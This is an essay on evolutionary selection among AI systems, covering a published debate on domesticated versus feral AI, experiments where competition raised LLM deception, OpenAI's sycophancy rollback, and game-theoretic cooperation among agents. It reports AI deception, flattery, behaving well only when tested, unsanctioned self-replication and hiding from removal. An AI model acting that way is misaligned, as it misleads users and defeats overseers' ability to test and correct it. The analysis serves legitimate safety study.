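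They object to the comparison with domestic animals because farmers mostly selected for traits that didn't affect their control over the animals, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability. Greater cognitive ability makes a system better at deceiving people and escaping their control, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. In terms of Lande's equation, they expect capability and controllability to have negative covariance, so selecting for one reduces the other.

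Boudry responded in the same journal with a commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*. In the longer version, he points out that people have selected chess programs for ability for decades, and that the programs now easily beat every grandmaster but are no harder to control. That is true, but a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that writes software and persuades people has abilities that directly affect whether anyone can stop it. A better reply, suggested by the foxes, is that breeders can select for controllability too. Whether controllability rises or falls then depends on how much weight developers give it compared with capability.

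Part of the exchange concerned how to act under uncertainty. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, invoke the precautionary principle, by which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that precaution can also do harm. When several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, they withheld a vaccine that prevented more clots than it caused. But he endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides disagree less about policy than about how near the danger is.

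### Whether a deployed model has anything at stake

Boudry argues that deception, in the biological sense, requires somebody who gains from it. A moth whose wings mimic something else leaves more offspring if the trick works, so genes for the pattern spread. He says a language model in use gains nothing comparable, because its propagation does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. He attributes the deception researchers have observed to the models' training on human writing, which leads them to produce deceptive text wherever a story seems to call for it.

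A company may test two versions of an assistant, find that customers prefer the one that flatters them, release that version and train the next one on its conversations. Flattery then spreads because it worked, as a useful wing pattern spreads among moths, without the model having to understand why. This selection happens between versions, since a copy of a model does not gain descendants by flattering a user in a single conversation.

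Boudry himself describes such a loop running in the opposite direction. In his earlier essay, he writes that deception appears to lower a model's fitness, because AI laboratories retrain models that deceive and select against the behaviour in later releases. If so, a model's propagation does depend on its deceptions, or at least on the ones that people notice. The behaviour's origin does not matter here, because selection can spread a habit learned from novels as easily as one that arose by mutation.

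Boudry reasonably doubts that the model wants to survive, and evidence that flattery spreads does not resolve those doubts.

### Selecting on visible behaviour

In their reply, Müller and colleagues argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems "phenotypically", by what the systems do, because nobody will understand how they work inside. Tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answers that breeders did the same for thousands of years, choosing dogs by their looks and behaviour without knowing anything about genes.

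The comparison with dog breeding is not entirely reassuring, because testing can miss rare failures that appear once a model is widely used. Suppose a model does something disastrous in one conversation out of a million. A developer who tests it in 10,000 conversations has about a 1 percent chance of seeing the failure at all. If customers hold 100 million conversations with it, they will see the failure about 100 times. A flaw in a popular model is present in every copy from the first day, whereas a dog with a hidden flaw endangers one household at a time and breeders have years to notice.

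The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it behaves better when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's cars did, more testing of the same kind will not help.

### How people could lose control of copying

Boudry and Friederich describe AI systems that copied themselves without supervision as having "gone feral", and they agree with Hendrycks that competition among such systems would be dangerous. Müller and colleagues cite one experiment in which AI systems replicated themselves without being explicitly told to, and another in which language models exploited security flaws to break into computers and copy themselves there. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities. But a system that can copy itself needs only heritable variation for selection to begin, and no developer would choose the criteria.

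Boudry considers it plausible that someone will eventually release a self-copying agent, through malice or by accident. Müller and colleagues also worry that an AI able to deceive people could use its influence over them to gain the ability to replicate.

Once feral systems exist, attempts to remove them select for the ones hardest to remove, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose there are 10,000 ordinary copies and 10 that are good at hiding, and each clean-up removes 99 percent of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones. The table shows the expected numbers.

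| | Ordinary copies | Hidden copies | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| After one clean-up | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| After two clean-ups | 1 | 2.5 | 71% |

If clean-ups remove almost all agents but the few survivors multiply again, most of their descendants will be good at hiding. Müller and colleagues therefore say that human control over AI reproduction has to be complete. They propose restricting replication and treating model variants as genetic material.

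Boudry accepts that feral AIs would be hard to eradicate but doubts that they would be catastrophic. Computer viruses and the people who fight them have been in an arms race for decades without either side winning permanently, and he expects well-behaved AIs to help hunt down the feral ones. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since most computer viruses do not evolve. In any case, selection among feral AIs would be unlikely to favour generosity towards people, because nobody would be rewarding it.

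### What audiences reward

People still control most of the copying of AI systems. Boudry sees strong pressure from companies, regulators and consumers for AIs that are obedient, helpful and cooperative. Müller and colleagues reply that selection happens at several stages. Even if a developer selects for docility, a platform that uses the model may select for whatever holds users' attention.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when language models are trained to win over an audience. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for election candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or story, and 20 simulated readers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model further on the message that most readers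 preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

Afterwards they compared the trained models with the originals on about 1,000 new items per task. With the second method, the trained models won 50.5 to 57.5 percent of the contests. They also used GPT-4o to check every message for harmful content, with the results below.

| Share of messages with | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
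|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation (elections) | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric (elections) | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation (social media) | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. In one case, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, which the product description never mentioned. In another, a trained model changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

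The percentages in the paper's abstract make the effect look larger and tidier than it is. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 40 percent, but only from about 9 pitches in 1,000 to 13. The abstract also pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, although the two numbers come from different training methods. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

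El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. Averaged over both models and both methods, misrepresentation again rose, by 18 percent, and populism rose by 19 percent. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Which harmful behaviours increase therefore depends on the audience. With the first audience, Llama's social media posts became more popular while disinformation in them fell, so a model can win readers over without spreading more disinformation.

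Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 paired comparisons (56 percent), but they judged only the text. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications. A customer who opens a parcel and finds a hard plastic case can return it and complain, which the simulated customers could not do.

### What clients reward

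In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied agents that compete for a contract. In one of their 50 scenarios, a clothing brand wants an online shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. A junior developer charges $3,500 but needs 21 days, and a senior one needs 10 days but charges $6,500. Each agent knows its own true price and speed. The client, played by GPT-4o, knows only what the bidders say, and a separate GPT-4o auditor compares their claims with the truth.

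After one session of five rounds, an agent learned whether it had won, reflected on the result and rewrote its own instructions. The table shows the results before and after this revision for agents with no instructions about deception.

| Model | Sessions with a false claim, before | After | Turns with a false claim, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 88% | 94% | 52% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84% | 92% | 40% | 60% |
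| Kimi-K2 | 88% | 92% | 44% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 98% | 64% | 78% |
| Grok-4 | 86% | 90% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 96% | 54% | 70% |

The agents misrepresented themselves in at least 84 percent of sessions before they had revised anything, so competition made an existing habit more frequent. They also seem to have done it knowingly. When Ying and colleagues asked them afterwards which of their statements had been deceptive, agents that had revised their instructions freely identified every deception the auditor had found.

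Reported win rates also rose, for example from 6 to 48 percent for GPT-5, but these figures are hard to interpret. Ying and colleagues told the client to name one of the two bidders as the winner, yet the two bidders' win rates never total more than 16 percent in the one-shot contests used for the "before" figures. They do not explain who won the rest.

Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is evolutionarily stable, but they did not test whether a few honest newcomers could spread among deceivers. Each agent revised its own instructions once, so the experiment involved learning rather than selection.

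Ying and colleagues also urged some agents to win honestly, warning them that being caught would ruin their reputation. Gemini then won every contest and made false claims in about 40 percent of its turns, compared with 82 percent when it revised its strategy freely. They write that honesty demands more "rhetorical intensity", because Gemini's and Kimi's intensity scores rose above 5 per session. But that score, as they define it, counts false claims. These bidders were making more false claims in fewer turns, so their results are weak evidence of how an honest bidder would do.

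The arena shows what happens when a buyer rewards promises. Ying and colleagues instructed the client to consider whether each bidder had explicitly promised to meet the requirements. In the online shop example, neither developer could truthfully promise to meet both the budget and the deadline. No one built the shop, so the client never saw a missed deadline, and a bidder's reputation did not carry over to the next contract.

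### A developer that selected for approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It praised poor ideas and encouraged users' anger and doubts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained the mistake in a post called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good, and users who received the new version in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it went ahead with the release.

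Users' clicks therefore shaped the model during training, and users' approval in the trial then helped this version to be chosen over the previous one. Each user was rating a reply that felt helpful at the time, and probably very few wanted a model that flattered them.

The correction supports Boudry's picture of domestication, since OpenAI noticed an unwanted trait and selected against it within days. The company also said it would test for sycophancy in future and block releases over such problems. But this flattery was so crude that users were posting examples of it online, and a subtler version might have passed the same trial and stayed. Customers also do not always want such corrections. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained about losing the older model's warmth that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

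### Being prosocial and appearing prosocial

The developer who pays a bonus of 2 for donating in the donation game has the same problem if some agents only pretend to donate. Suppose that pretending is free, that a check exposes a pretender with probability d, and that it wrongly rejects a real donor with probability m. All agents receive the same donations from others, so the difference between them comes from the bonus and the cost:

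- real donors: 2(1 − m) − 1
- pretenders: 2(1 − d)
- open defectors: 0

Donors do better than pretenders only if d − m is greater than 0.5, where d is the share of pretenders a check exposes and m is the share of donors it rejects. A check that exposes 90 percent of pretenders and rejects 10 percent of donors puts donors ahead by 0.6. With a check that exposes 60 percent and rejects 30 percent, donors score 0.4 and pretenders 0.8. Both beat open defectors, so at first the developer sees fewer agents that openly refuse to help. But pretenders then replace the donors until no agent donates.

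A larger bonus makes a weak check more useful. If the bonus is 10 instead of 2, d − m needs to exceed only 0.1. However, the larger bonus also makes it worth spending more on a convincing pretence. The threshold also falls when pretending costs more. If it costs 0.8, d − m needs to exceed only 0.1 even with the original bonus. Convincing someone who speaks both languages that an agent is a good translator takes about as much effort as being one, because the agent has to translate well, whereas adopting a caring tone takes almost no effort.

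Economists distinguish between goods that people can judge before buying, such as a chair, goods they can judge only after using them, such as a restaurant meal, and goods they may be unable to judge even then, such as an engine repair they don't understand. AI services include all three. A programmer can run an agent's code before accepting it. A traveller finds out only after the stay whether the hotel an assistant recommended was any good. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a marriage may never know if the advice was good, and will remember mainly how kind it sounded. Selection for appearances should be strongest in cases like the last one, where concern for the user also matters most.

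Buyers can rely on regulators and public safety records for some of the checking. Boudry and Friederich add nuclear power to Hendrycks's example of aviation, since both became safer under competition and regulation. Airlines publish their safety records, and crashes make the news. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, revelations about the airline's poor security and the resulting legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI can fail in many more ways than a reactor can, which makes it harder to decide in advance what to inspect.

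Even a well-informed person may choose a harmful agent if the harm falls on someone else. Airline passengers care about safety because a crash would harm them. In El and Zou's sales task, however, the seller chooses the model and the customer reads the pitch, so a seller who knows that the agent invents product details may keep it for that reason. El and Zou based their test for misrepresentation on the US law against deceptive trade practices. Whether a seller replaces or copies an agent that calls hard plastic silicone may depend on whether the seller expects regulators to enforce that law.

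## Repeated dealings, reputation and punishment

A developer can reward generous agents with a bonus for donating. Other agents can also reward them by helping only agents that help others. Nobody has to direct this second kind of reward, so it could work in an open ecosystem as well as under a breeder. But it requires agents to meet again, or at least to hear about one another.

### The chance of meeting again

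Suppose the same two players meet again with probability w after each round of the donation game. Biologists call the exchange of help between such partners direct reciprocity. Its best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) compares tit-for-tat with always defecting.

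A pair plays 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Over the whole relationship, the expected payoffs are

- two tit-for-tat players: (b − c)/(1 − w) each
- a defector who meets tit-for-tat: b, all of it from the first round
- tit-for-tat when it meets a defector: −c
- two defectors: 0 each

A population of tit-for-tat players can keep defectors out if (b − c)/(1 − w) is greater than b, which simplifies to

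w > c/b.

With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the chance of meeting again, w, has to exceed one third for tit-for-tat players to earn more from each other than a defector earns from them. At w = 0.5, a pair plays two rounds on average, so tit-for-tat players earn 4 from each other and a defector earns 3 from them. At w = 0.2, they earn 2.5 and the defector still earns 3. The size of the benefit matters here, unlike among strangers, because a defector receives it only in the first round.

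Tit-for-tat can keep defectors out of a population more easily than it can replace them. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses 1 to each new partner and gains nothing. Tit-for-tat players do better than defectors only when their share of the population is above c(1 − w)/(w(b − c)). In the running example, that threshold is 50 percent at w = 0.5 and about 6 percent at w = 0.9. Animals had to reach such a share by luck or by living near relatives, but a software company can reach it by releasing a large number of reciprocating agents on the same day.

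### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and played them all against one another. Tit-for-tat, entered by Anatol Rapoport, won. Axelrod published the results and held a second, larger tournament. The entrants knew which program they had to beat, but tit-for-tat won again. It can never outscore its partner in a match, since it never defects more often than the partner does, but it won on total points because so many of its matches settled into mutual cooperation.

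Tit-for-tat's weakness is that it cannot recover from a mistake. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates in turn, and they keep alternating. Each then averages a payoff of 1 per round instead of 2. Another accident may restore cooperation or leave both defecting. Over a long enough match, the average falls to 1 no matter how rare accidents are. Software agents have such accidents too, because a lost message or a misread reply can look like a refusal.

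A more forgiving version, generous tit-for-tat, sometimes cooperates after a defection. If it does so with probability g, a partner who always defects receives an average of 3g per round, while a partner who always cooperates receives 2. Always defecting therefore gives the partner more than always cooperating if g is above two thirds. Another successful strategy, called win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one.

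### Extortion and generosity

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson surprised game theorists by finding strategies that let one player fix the relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. Some of these strategies are extortionate. In a donation game where a cooperator gives up 1 point so that its partner gains 3, an extortioner could cooperate with probability 0.6 after its partner has cooperated and never after its partner has defected. A partner who always cooperates then earns 3 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.8 per round, and the extortioner earns 3 − 0.6 = 2.4. If the partner cooperates only half the time, both amounts halve. The extortioner earns three times as much as its partner in both cases, and the partner earns most by always cooperating.

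In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) asked how such strategies would do in an evolving population. They contrasted extortion with generous strategies, which accept a lower payoff than their partner's whenever mutual cooperation breaks down. One generous strategy always returns cooperation and forgives a quarter of defections. The table shows what this strategy and the extortioner earn per round in a long match.

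| | Against a generous player | Against an extortioner |
|---|---|---|
| **Generous player earns** | 2 | 0.36 |
| **Extortioner earns** | 1.09 | 0 |

When the two meet, the extortioner wins by 1.09 to 0.36. But with either type of partner, a generous player earns more than an extortioner would, so in a large population generous players have the higher average whatever the mix. Extortion succeeds when a player competes mainly with its own partner, as in a population of two. For the same reason, when the population in Huynh and colleagues' public goods games grew from six to thirty, a different model won at the higher risks.

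Stewart and Plotkin's simulations also used a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. They started populations of 100 with extortionate strategies and let players copy one another by the Fermi rule, and the populations evolved towards generosity. When they allowed every strategy that depends only on the previous round, populations spent over 100 times longer near the most robust generous strategies than expected by chance. Extortion did well only in very small populations. But the successful strategies were not very generous. Under Stewart and Plotkin's condition, a strategy of the kind in the table can forgive at most about 29 percent of defections and still withstand all rivals in a large population, far below the two thirds at which defection becomes advantageous.

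*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) likewise found that in reasonably large populations extortion helps cooperation to evolve but does not last. Extortion does particularly well, however, when two separate populations adapt to each other, and it benefits the one that evolves more slowly. This may matter for markets, where agents that buy and agents that sell could form two such populations. Some strategies avoid the choice between winning matches and doing well overall. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020) describes one that sustains mutual cooperation and never lets its partner come out ahead.

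### Strategies written by language models

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which GPT-4o then turned into programs. Each model wrote 25 strategies for every combination of attitude (aggressive, cooperative or neutral) and prompt style. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds. In each round, players earned 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected, while a lone defector earned 5 and its partner 0.

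They then simulated selection in populations of twelve agents, using what biologists call a Moran process. Each agent had an attitude and drew one of that attitude's 25 strategies at random for every match. After all the agents had played one another, the simulation chose one with probability proportional to its total payoff and replaced a randomly chosen agent with a copy of it. It repeated this until only one attitude was left.

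With GPT-4o's standard strategies, aggressive agents beat cooperative ones by 2.09 points a round to 1.55. But cooperative agents earned 3.00 points a round when playing each other, while aggressive agents earned only 1.81. Much like extortioners, aggressive agents won their matches, but cooperative agents usually took over the population unless aggressive agents were already in the majority.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how often aggressive agents took over, with the range across all combinations of model and prompt. "Noise" means that each move had a 10 percent chance of switching to its opposite. If attitude made no difference, aggressive agents would take over in proportion to their starting share.

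| Aggressive agents at the start | Noise | Expected by chance | Willis and colleagues | Zúñiga Bolívar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | No | 33% | 4–19% | 2–27% |
| 4 of 12 | Yes | 33% | 15–37% | 14–40% |
| 8 of 12 | No | 67% | 35–66% | 12–65% |
| 8 of 12 | Yes | 67% | 41–63% | 52–77% |

Without noise, aggressive agents did worse than chance in every combination. In ten of Zúñiga Bolívar's twelve combinations, cooperative agents won most often when the types started in equal numbers. In the other two, neutral agents, which cooperated almost as much, won slightly more often. Noise helped the aggressive agents in all twelve. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise disguises exploitation, because a partner can't tell a deliberate defection from an accident. With noise and an aggressive majority, aggressive agents did better than chance in three combinations, at 70, 73 and 77 percent, all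 involving Google's models.

Zúñiga Bolívar warns against concluding that the provider causes such differences. Each company's own model turned its strategies into code, so programming skill could affect the results. The two Google models also differed considerably from each other.

The label "aggressive" can also mislead. In both studies, models that criticised and rewrote their strategies produced more successful aggressive ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised the rate of takeover by an aggressive majority from 12 to 59 percent without noise. But rewriting also made the aggressive agents much more cooperative with each other. Pairs of them earned 2.43 points a round, up from 1.00 before rewriting and close to the 3 points for full cooperation. Many of these takeovers would therefore have done the population little harm.

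These experiments could select only among attitudes that the researchers had asked for, so the results depend on how well the models write each kind of strategy. Willis and colleagues found that the models were better at writing cooperative strategies. A skilled programmer might produce a more dangerous aggressive agent than any in the table.

In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, fifty GPT-4o agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas for 100 generations. Their strategies were prompts written in English, French or Hindi, which multiplied and mutated. Cooperation persisted in every language and on every network. It was highest on scale-free networks, where a few agents have many connections and most have few. It swung widely when every agent was connected to every other, and also when all connections ran through one central agent. French populations were the most volatile, and Hindi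 ones drifted towards defection. This drift doesn't necessarily mean that selection favours defection, because a model that made Hindi prompts slightly less trusting each time it rewrote them would cause the same drift without selection.

### Reputation

Many dealings between software agents will be between strangers who never meet again. Helping can still pay if others learn of it, which biologists call indirect reciprocity. Suppose a cooperator helps everyone except partners it knows to be defectors, and let q be the probability that it knows a given partner's record. Cooperators earn b − c from each other. A defector gets the benefit only from cooperators who don't know its record, so it earns b(1 − q) on average. Cooperators can keep defectors out if b − c is greater than b(1 − q), or

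q > c/b.

This condition has the same form as the one for meeting again, and the threshold in the running example is again one third. If cooperators know half of their partners' records, they earn 2 per encounter and a defector among them earns 1.5. If they know only a fifth, the defector earns 2.4, which is more than the cooperators earn.

The calculation leaves out how an agent gets its record. Under the simplest rule, image scoring, helping improves an agent's reputation and refusing damages it. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, explain why cooperation under this rule is unstable. When there are no defectors, agents that help everybody do as well as agents that refuse to help known defectors. The agents that help everybody can therefore become common by chance, which allows defectors to return. Image scoring also penalises an agent for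 refusing to help a defector, even though such refusals keep defectors out.

A better norm has to judge an action partly by who it affects. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) found in *Stern-Judging* that selection in their model led to a norm under which an agent earns a good reputation by helping agents with good reputations or refusing to help those with bad ones, and a bad reputation by doing the reverse. Under this norm, an agent that helps everyone loses its good reputation as soon as someone sees it help a defector.

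In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) examined which norms language models apply. They gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of someone who helped or refused to help another person, along with the other person's reputation, and asked whether the first person was good or bad. Nearly all the models rated people as good for helping someone of good reputation and bad for refusing. Their ratings differed when the other person had a bad reputation.

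To find out whether this disagreement matters, Pires and colleagues simulated 100 people playing donation games in which help gave the recipient five times what it cost the helper. Each person always helped, never helped, or helped only those in good standing, and people tended to copy those who earned more. Everyone saw every interaction and applied the same norm. The last column gives the average level of cooperation, from 0 to 1.

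| Norm | Helping a person of bad reputation | Refusing to help one | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern-judging | bad | good | 0.96 |
| Simple standing | good | good | 0.75 |
| Image scoring | good | bad | 0.51 |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 0.24 |

Shunning does so badly because anyone who deals with a person of bad reputation gets a bad reputation too, whatever they do. Soon few people are left whom others can help without being judged badly. Most of the language models fell between image scoring and simple standing, and newer versions tended to be closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern-judging.

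The ranking changed when people formed their own opinions instead of sharing one public record. Cooperation under Llama 3.3's norm fell almost to zero. If Ann thinks Carl is bad and Ben thinks he is good, stern-judging makes them disagree about everyone who helps or refuses Carl, and then about everyone who deals with those people. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which is close to image scoring, produced only moderate cooperation but lost much less of it, because Ann and Ben can agree that someone helped Carl even when they disagree about him. When Pires and colleagues told several models to maximise cooperation, the models moved towards image scoring, which suits a population without public records but not one with them.

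These simulations concern people who take their moral judgements from language models. The same calculations would apply if agents used language models to decide which other agents to trust. A change of model could then alter the level of cooperation even if every agent started out just as generous as before.

### Reputation among language-model agents

Vallinder and Hughes ran the best-known early experiment on whether cooperation of this kind evolves among language models. Twelve copies of one model wrote strategies and played twelve rounds of a donation game in which the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. No pair met twice. Donors saw what the recipient had last given, what that recipient's partner had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. The six richest agents survived into the next generation, joined by six new ones that wrote their strategies after reading the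 survivors'. Each run lasted ten generations, and the researchers did five runs for each model.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average wealth rose over the generations, which in this game means that agents donated more. With GPT-4o it fell in all five runs, and Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement. Even Claude's success depended on how much the first generation donated. That generation gave away 50 to 54 percent of its resources on average in the three runs where cooperation grew, and 44 and 47 percent in the two where it failed.

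All three models are long out of date, and the experiment cannot show that selection caused the changes in cooperation. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Cooperation might therefore have risen with Claude and fallen with GPT-4o even if the survivors had been picked at random. Pilgrim and colleagues included random selection in their arithmetic market for this reason. There is some sign of selection in the best Claude run, where the survivors had given more than the discarded agents in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run, but Vallinder and Hughes call the effect quite weak.

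Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, gave agents no automatic record of one another's behaviour and never paired the same two agents twice. They told each agent to maximise its own long-term payoff. In one version, only the donor and recipient knew what the donor had done. In another, the recipient could post a public comment about it.

Zhu and colleagues first proved what perfectly self-interested players would do. If everyone knows when the game will end, nobody donates. The last donor has nothing to gain from a good reputation, so the one before has nothing to gain either, and so on back to the beginning. Nobody donates in a game with no end either, if players don't hear about other people's dealings. With public gossip and no known end, cooperation is possible if players value the next round at least c/b times as much as the present one. It is not guaranteed, because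 defecting is still the best reply if everyone ignores the gossip.

The four models classed as reasoning models behaved much as the theory predicts. They never donated without gossip. With gossip and no fixed end, they donated in 69 to 100 percent of rounds. When the game had a known end, they mostly refused even with gossip. The four chat models were less consistent. GPT-4o Mini, for example, donated in 36 percent of rounds without gossip, when it had nothing to gain from donating, and in 99 percent with gossip.

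Gossip also offered some protection against cheats. Agents gradually stopped helping an agent that always defected. When two defectors praised each other and slandered everyone else, agents based on most of the models still did better than the pair, because they compared the gossip with their own experience.

These agents did not need empathy to cooperate. They wrote in their notes that donating would build a reputation and bring future help, and the reasoning models gave nothing once that prospect was gone. Tit-for-tat does not need empathy either, since a two-line program can play it. Selection through reputation would favour an agent that helps only when it expects a return over one that also helps when nobody will find out, unless a disposition such as guilt made the second agent a more reliable partner and others could detect this.

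### Punishment and voted norms

Refusing to help a defector is a mild sanction that saves the refuser money. Agents can also pay to harm a defector. Suppose a punisher pays 1 to take 2 from the defector. A defector in the donation game saves 1 by not donating, so it loses by defecting if the chance of punishment is above one half. But a cooperator who leaves the punishing to others gets the same protection and keeps the money, so selection among cooperators favours those who don't punish. Punishment can support cooperation, but something else, such as a reputation for punishing, has to offset what punishers spend.

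Vallinder and Hughes also tested punishment on the same terms. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's populations became richer on average, although they punished in only 0.06 percent of encounters. Gemini 1.5 Flash punished in 14 percent and became much poorer. The threat of punishment may have kept Claude's agents cooperating, but their results varied so much between runs that five runs are not strong evidence. The harm to Gemini is easier to explain and resembles what mutual punishment did to o3-mini's groups.

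Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, combined punishment with rules that agents made for themselves. Their agents fished from a shared lake whose stock regrew each round. An agent that caught too little starved, and if the group caught too much the stock collapsed. Agents could give up some of their own resources to punish one another, saw how well others were doing, and voted each round on a common rule for fishing. Nobody told them how their catches would affect the stock later. A run ended when the stock collapsed, an agent starved, or 50 rounds had passed. The researchers compared seven models, with ten runs for each condition.

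Gupta and colleagues then switched off parts of the system for three of the models. When agents could neither learn from others' success nor vote on a rule, runs lasted 16.2 rounds on average, compared with 21.0 across all versions of the experiment. With learning alone they lasted 17.6 rounds, and with voting alone 27.1. Voting without learning worked especially well for groups that started out selfish, whose runs lasted 38.2 rounds. They suggest that selfish agents who can see one another's results copy whoever has just caught the most, which depletes the lake's fish.

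An agreed rule thus helped these groups more than imitating successful agents, the process that most resembles selection. However, the language models read about others' results and decided what to do, rather than copying strategies directly. This was learning within a group, so it is weak evidence about which agents an operator would keep. The experiment also does not measure what punishment contributed. Gupta and colleagues tested removing punishment only with simple rule-based agents, whose cooperation then declined quickly.

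Restraint sometimes hurt the group too. When the lake's fish stock regrew quickly, groups of smaller models that began with altruistic principles sometimes caught so little that a member starved.

### Where reciprocity breaks down

Direct reciprocity fails when partners are unlikely to meet again or when they know which meeting will be their last. Software agents often work on a single task with a clear end. Operators can reduce the problem by leaving the end date open or keeping a record that outlasts the task, so that an agent's conduct in the last round of one contract affects its chance of getting the next.

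A record is useful only if it stays attached to the agent that earned it. In an anonymous market q is zero. Cheap new identities have nearly the same effect, because an agent with a bad record can register under another name. Suppose everyone in the donation game trusts newcomers. An agent that takes the benefit of 3, gives nothing and changes its name after every encounter earns 3 minus the price of a name, while an honest agent earns 2. Honesty therefore earns more only if a new name costs more than 1, the amount an agent saves each time it refuses to give.

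Alternatively, the others could refuse to help a newcomer until it had made one donation. The cheat would then lose 1 in one encounter and gain 3 in the next, an average of 1 per encounter, which is less than an honest agent would get. But every honest newcomer would have to make the same unrewarded donation, and these losses would add up in a market where new agents arrive all the time. The rule also fails if an operator builds up an account's reputation with a cooperative agent and then runs a different model or prompt behind the same name, a form of cheating that people can't easily copy.

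Reputations are harder to know in large populations. An agent that can keep track of 200 others knows 40 percent of its partners in a population of 500, but only 20 percent in a population of 1,000. In the running example, 40 percent is enough and 20 percent is not. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* lists limited memory and misread behaviour among the reasons why direct reciprocity also becomes difficult as populations grow. Software can store far more records than a person can remember, so misreading and false reports are probably harder problems for artificial agents than limited memory.

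In group tasks, an agent that stops contributing to a shared pool to punish a defector hurts the cooperators just as much. Suppose each member contributes only if everyone did so in the previous round, and each has a 1 percent chance of failing by accident. A pair gets through a round without an accident 98 percent of the time, but a group of 100 does so only 37 percent of the time. Forgiving a few failures would keep an accident from ending cooperation, but it would also let a few members stop contributing on purpose. The favourable results for language models come mostly from pairs in small populations. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that when Willis and colleagues extended their work to hundreds of agents in 2026, newer models made outcomes worse.

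## Cooperation among copies and relatives

Reciprocity supports cooperation because help comes back to the agent that gave it. A worker ant that feeds the queen gets nothing back, but the genes behind her behaviour still spread because the queen carries copies of many of them and passes them on. Copies of an AI model resemble one another far more closely than ants in a nest do, so the same process could be stronger among them.

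### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection favours such sacrifices. A trait that costs its bearer c and gives another individual b spreads if

rb > c,

where r is the relatedness between the two. People often think of r as a measure of family ties, with one half for full siblings and one eighth for cousins. In the most general version of the rule, however, r is a statistical association between the genes of those who interact, as the philosopher Birch (2017) explains in *The inclusive fitness controversy*. *On the suitability of the 2 x 2 games* describes it as the probability that the recipient carries the donor's altruistic gene, over and above that gene's frequency in the whole population.

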